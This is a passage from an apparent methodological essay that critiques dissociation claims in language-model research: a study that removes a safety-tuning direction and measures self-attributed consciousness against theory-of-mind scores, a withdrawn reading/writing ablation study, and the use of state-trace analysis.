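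But the drop disappeared when the models answered without written reasoning. HI-ToM scores rose by 2.0 points and MoToMQA scores fell by 3.3, the reverse of the pattern in the table. This looks more like noise than a consistent loss. Also, at least one HI-ToM question is only about where an object really is, so a model can answer it by tracking the object without tracking anyone's mental state.

Averaging over the three models hides large differences between them:

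| Change after the removal | Llama-3-8B | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consciousness rating (0 to 10) | +0.67 | +3.64 | +1.97 |
| MoToMQA (points) | −8.57 | +10.00 | +5.71 |
| HI-ToM (points) | −0.50 | −4.00 | −8.00 |
| SimpleToM (points) | −2.75 | +2.75 | +2.25 |

The average of +2.38 on MoToMQA combines a drop of almost 9 points with a rise of 10. Kim and colleagues say the differences between models were not significant and that this confirms a consistent dissociation. But the difference between Llama and the smaller Gemma is 18.6 points, with a standard error of 10. A test this imprecise cannot show whether the models behave alike or differ.

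The relevant end of a 95% interval depends on the question. If safety tuning had suppressed theory of mind along with self-attribution, and the removal undid both effects, theory-of-mind scores should have risen. The upper ends of the intervals allow a rise of at most 0.8 points on HI-ToM and 3.9 on SimpleToM, but up to 9.7 on MoToMQA. The lower ends are relevant to whether theory of mind depends on the removed direction, and they allow losses of up to 9 points on HI-ToM.

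Even precise scores would leave four problems. One is that the result is a single dissociation, so theory of mind may only be less sensitive than self-attribution to the same change, as in a resource artefact. To address this, a second intervention would have to change theory of mind without changing the self-attribution ratings. The ablations that Tsvilodub and colleagues used to weaken theory of mind could provide this test if someone also asked the ablated models about their own minds.

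The removal also released a tendency to claim consciousness and did not take away a capability. The original models could presumably have made such claims but were less inclined to. Neither version lacked anything that theory of mind might need, so the experiment cannot show whether theory of mind would survive in a model that could not represent itself as having mental states.

Kim and colleagues treat each edited model as a stand-in for one that never had safety tuning. But removing a direction leaves tuning's other changes to the weights in place. If one of those changes had damaged theory of mind, the removal would not repair it, and the score would stay the same despite the damage. The direct test is to train two copies of a base model, one with the safety examples and one without.

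The comparison of directions does include a model from before tuning, but it covers only one model family, and tuning taught that model much more than safety. A cosine also does not show which directions later layers use. In the last layer, the two cosines changed by −0.41 and +0.14, so the theory-of-mind direction did move there. The average change is near zero because increases in some layers offset decreases in others. Kim and colleagues found this direction by contrasting right and wrong answers to MoToMQA, so it may represent correctness in general rather than reasoning about minds.

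In these three models, removing one direction made self-attributions of mind rise by about 2 points out of 10, while average accuracy on each theory-of-mind test changed by less than 10 points. This supports only the weaker conclusion that a large change in one does not always bring a large change in the other. It does not show that safety tuning left theory of mind unharmed or that the two have separate mechanisms.

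### Reading and writing from the same probabilities

Ratings from 0 to 10 are hard to compare with percentages of right answers, but at least the two come from different questions. Two scores from the same output are even harder to interpret.

Brain damage leaves some people able to write but not read, and others able to read but not write. In *Reading Without a Reader* (July 2026), Saldaña Ulloa tried to test whether language models would also lose either ability while keeping the other. The attempt failed in three designs, and Saldaña Ulloa withdrew the test and explained why.

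Comprehension meant giving the correct written form a higher probability than a competing form. Production meant writing the correct form when always choosing the most likely continuation. The first design looked for items that a model could produce but not comprehend, but no such item can exist when both forms are single words or word fragments. A model that writes "are" has given it a higher probability than every other word, including "is", so it automatically passes the comprehension test. Such items are possible when forms are made of several fragments, but only one of the 50 items built for this purpose suited both of the required model families.

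The original items were also flawed because comprehension was at 100% on one type of item and production was at 0% on the other. Subtracting one overall score from the other therefore gave the number of apparent dissociations, so that number could not show whether the two abilities occurred together.

Saldaña Ulloa next ablated one component at a time and compared the damage to comprehension with the damage to production. The two must be measured on a common scale. Suppose ablating one attention head lowers comprehension by 0.2 and production by 0.3, and ablating another lowers comprehension by 1 and production by 40. Subtracting the comprehension drop from the production drop makes the second head look highly specific to production, but production scores may vary more than comprehension scores in general.

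The usual remedy is to divide each drop by the typical spread of drops on that score. It failed here because a few ablations did far more damage than most. In GPT-2, the largest drop in production was more than a hundred times the median. Saldaña Ulloa tried three ways of standardising the scores, but each resulting index correlated at 0.94 or higher with damage to production alone and picked out the ablations that damaged the model most.

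Ranking the ablations separately by each kind of damage removed that bias. But the difference between an ablation's two ranks, expressed as a share of the list, cannot exceed 1. With several hundred ablations, chance alone produced differences as large as 0.96, so even a perfectly selective ablation could hardly have stood out.

The third approach combined all the ablations. Among those that disturbed the model's output by similar amounts, the ones that did more harm to comprehension also tended to do more harm to production, with rank correlations of 0.22 to 0.48 in three models. This might suggest that reading and writing share machinery, but the two scores were

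comprehension = a − b

production = a − c

where a is the average log-probability of the correct form, b that of its competitor and c that of the model's top choice. Suppose a is −2, b is −4 and c is −1, so comprehension is 2 and production is −1. If an ablation lowers a to −3 and leaves the others alone, both scores fall by 1, although only one number has changed. Changes in a accounted for 96% of the variation in damage to production and 57% of the variation in damage to comprehension. When Saldaña Ulloa removed the shared term algebraically, the correlation fell to 0.13, which is barely distinguishable from chance.

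Saldaña Ulloa concludes that no pair of scores from a model's output can isolate reading from writing. The three failures don't justify so broad a conclusion, because they concern scores that use the same probabilities at the same place in a text. Researchers could measure comprehension with questions about a passage and production with the quality of a longer piece of writing. These measures would depend on different probabilities, and Saldaña Ulloa accepts that scoring longer texts might work. In the discussion, Saldaña Ulloa still describes the models' behaviour as showing no dissociation between reading and writing, which the withdrawn tests cannot support.

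A separate result about the weights of the Pythia models still holds. The numbers that represent words at the input resemble those that represent them at the output, with a similarity between 0.23 and 0.35 on a scale from unrelated to identical. This similarity does not show whether one ability could fail without the other.

Experiments that compare arithmetic with agreement mostly avoid the shared term, because the two tasks have different prompts and different right answers. There is still no common scale for comparing the two tasks.

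### Scores that only put conditions in order

Dunn and Kirsner recommend looking for the reversed association, which needs no common scale because it depends only on the direction in which each score moves. Dunn, Kalish and Newell (2014), in *State-trace analysis can be an appropriate tool*, explain the reasoning with an idea from the psychologist Geoffrey Loftus. Nobody knows exactly how a test score depends on the mental quantity behind it, such as the strength of a memory. Researchers can usually assume only that the score does not fall when the quantity increases.

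In state-trace analysis, researchers plot scores on one task against scores on another, with one point for each condition. If a single curve that only rises or only falls passes through all the points, one underlying quantity can explain them. The following example applies this to a spared ability in an invented network.

| Condition | Agreement | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | 95% | 90% |
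| Light ablation | 70% | 89% or 91% |
| Heavy ablation | 60% | 60% |

The light ablation seems to impair agreement and spare arithmetic. If arithmetic scores 89% after this ablation, both scores fall at every step, and one quantity can explain the results. If it scores 91%, arithmetic rises while agreement falls, and then both fall. Under the assumption about scores, one quantity cannot produce this pattern, which is called a reversed association. The conclusion depends on a 2-point difference, and a test with 100 questions could not measure arithmetic that precisely.

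Dunn and colleagues therefore hold that a dissociation that relies on the absence of an effect "sits on the fence" and has no evidential value. This is too strict if the spared score is well below its ceiling and equivalence tests show that it stays level while the other score falls a long way. A single quantity could still explain both results, but only if arithmetic happened to be insensitive to it over just that range, so separate parts might be the better explanation, in Davies's terms. When the spared score is at its ceiling, that insensitivity is expected, and Dunn and colleagues are right.

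Ashby accepted that a single dissociation is weak evidence but argued that ten could be strong evidence if a theory with several systems had predicted all ten and no known theory with one system could explain them. Dunn and colleagues replied that even a hundred dissociations provide no support if each is consistent with one quantity. The two positions need not conflict for ablations, because researchers can apply ten ablations to copies of one network and plot all the results on the same graph. Ten results that each fit a curve separately may not all fit the same curve.

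The choice of participants can also decide the outcome. In one experiment, people who had to hold extra information in memory were worse at learning categories defined by a rule, but learned other categories about as well as before. The researchers inferred two learning systems from this result. Newell, Dunn and Kalish later tested the same dissociation and found that one quantity could explain it once they excluded people who had learned nothing. Ablation experiments may have a similar problem if they include questions that the model could not answer even before the ablation.

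State-trace analysis would have solved Saldaña Ulloa's problem of scale, because it never compares a drop in comprehension with a drop in production. It would not have solved the problem of the shared probabilities. If b and c vary independently, the points will not lie on one curve, but this shows only that the probabilities of the competitor and the top choice can change separately. Dunn and colleagues give an example of the opposite problem, in which two scores always lie on one curve because of how researchers calculate them. If q is the rate of correct "yes" answers minus the rate of false ones, and "yes" is the right answer to half the questions, the proportion correct is (1 + q)/2. Plotting this proportion against q gives a straight line however many processes produced the answers.

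Kim and colleagues' results are not enough for this analysis because they tested each model in only two conditions, intact and edited. A rising or falling curve can be drawn through any two points unless they match on one score and differ on the other. Removing the direction by varying amounts and adding a different ablation would provide more points. With only two, even perfectly measured scores could not rule out a single quantity that raises self-attribution and slightly raises or lowers theory of mind.

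Accuracy may also be the wrong score for true-or-false questions. Ashby pointed out that accuracy can peak at a moderate inclination to answer "yes" and fall on either side, which violates the assumption that more of the quantity never lowers the score. Dunn and colleagues recommend scoring the two kinds of error separately. Removing the direction made models readier to agree that things have minds, so it might also have made them readier to answer "true" on MoToMQA. Suppose the test had equal numbers of true and false statements, and accuracy rose from 60% to 75% on the true ones and fell from 70% to 55% on the false ones. Overall accuracy would stay at 65%, so an equivalence test on it would not detect a substantial change in how the model answered.

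Finding a reversed association would still leave open how the underlying processes are related. Kadlec and van Rooij, in *Beyond Existence*, correct a claim by Dunn and Kirsner that the processes must be independent, meaning that the level of one does not fix the level of the other. Their counterexample has one process at level p and a second whose level is always −p². If one score is p and the other is the sum of the two levels, p − p², the results are:

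| Level p | Score on task A (p) | Score on task B (p − p²) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.16 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.09 |

Both scores rise at first, and then A rises while B falls. This is a reversed association, even though p alone determines both scores. A neural network could produce the same pattern if a later component opposes an earlier one, as the counterweights studied by Ahmad and colleagues do, and if its response grows faster than the signal it opposes. Researchers could then ablate the earlier component by different amounts and see B improve while A declines, even though both abilities depend on that component throughout. Freezing the later component at its output in the intact network would reveal this dependence, because B would then fall along with A.
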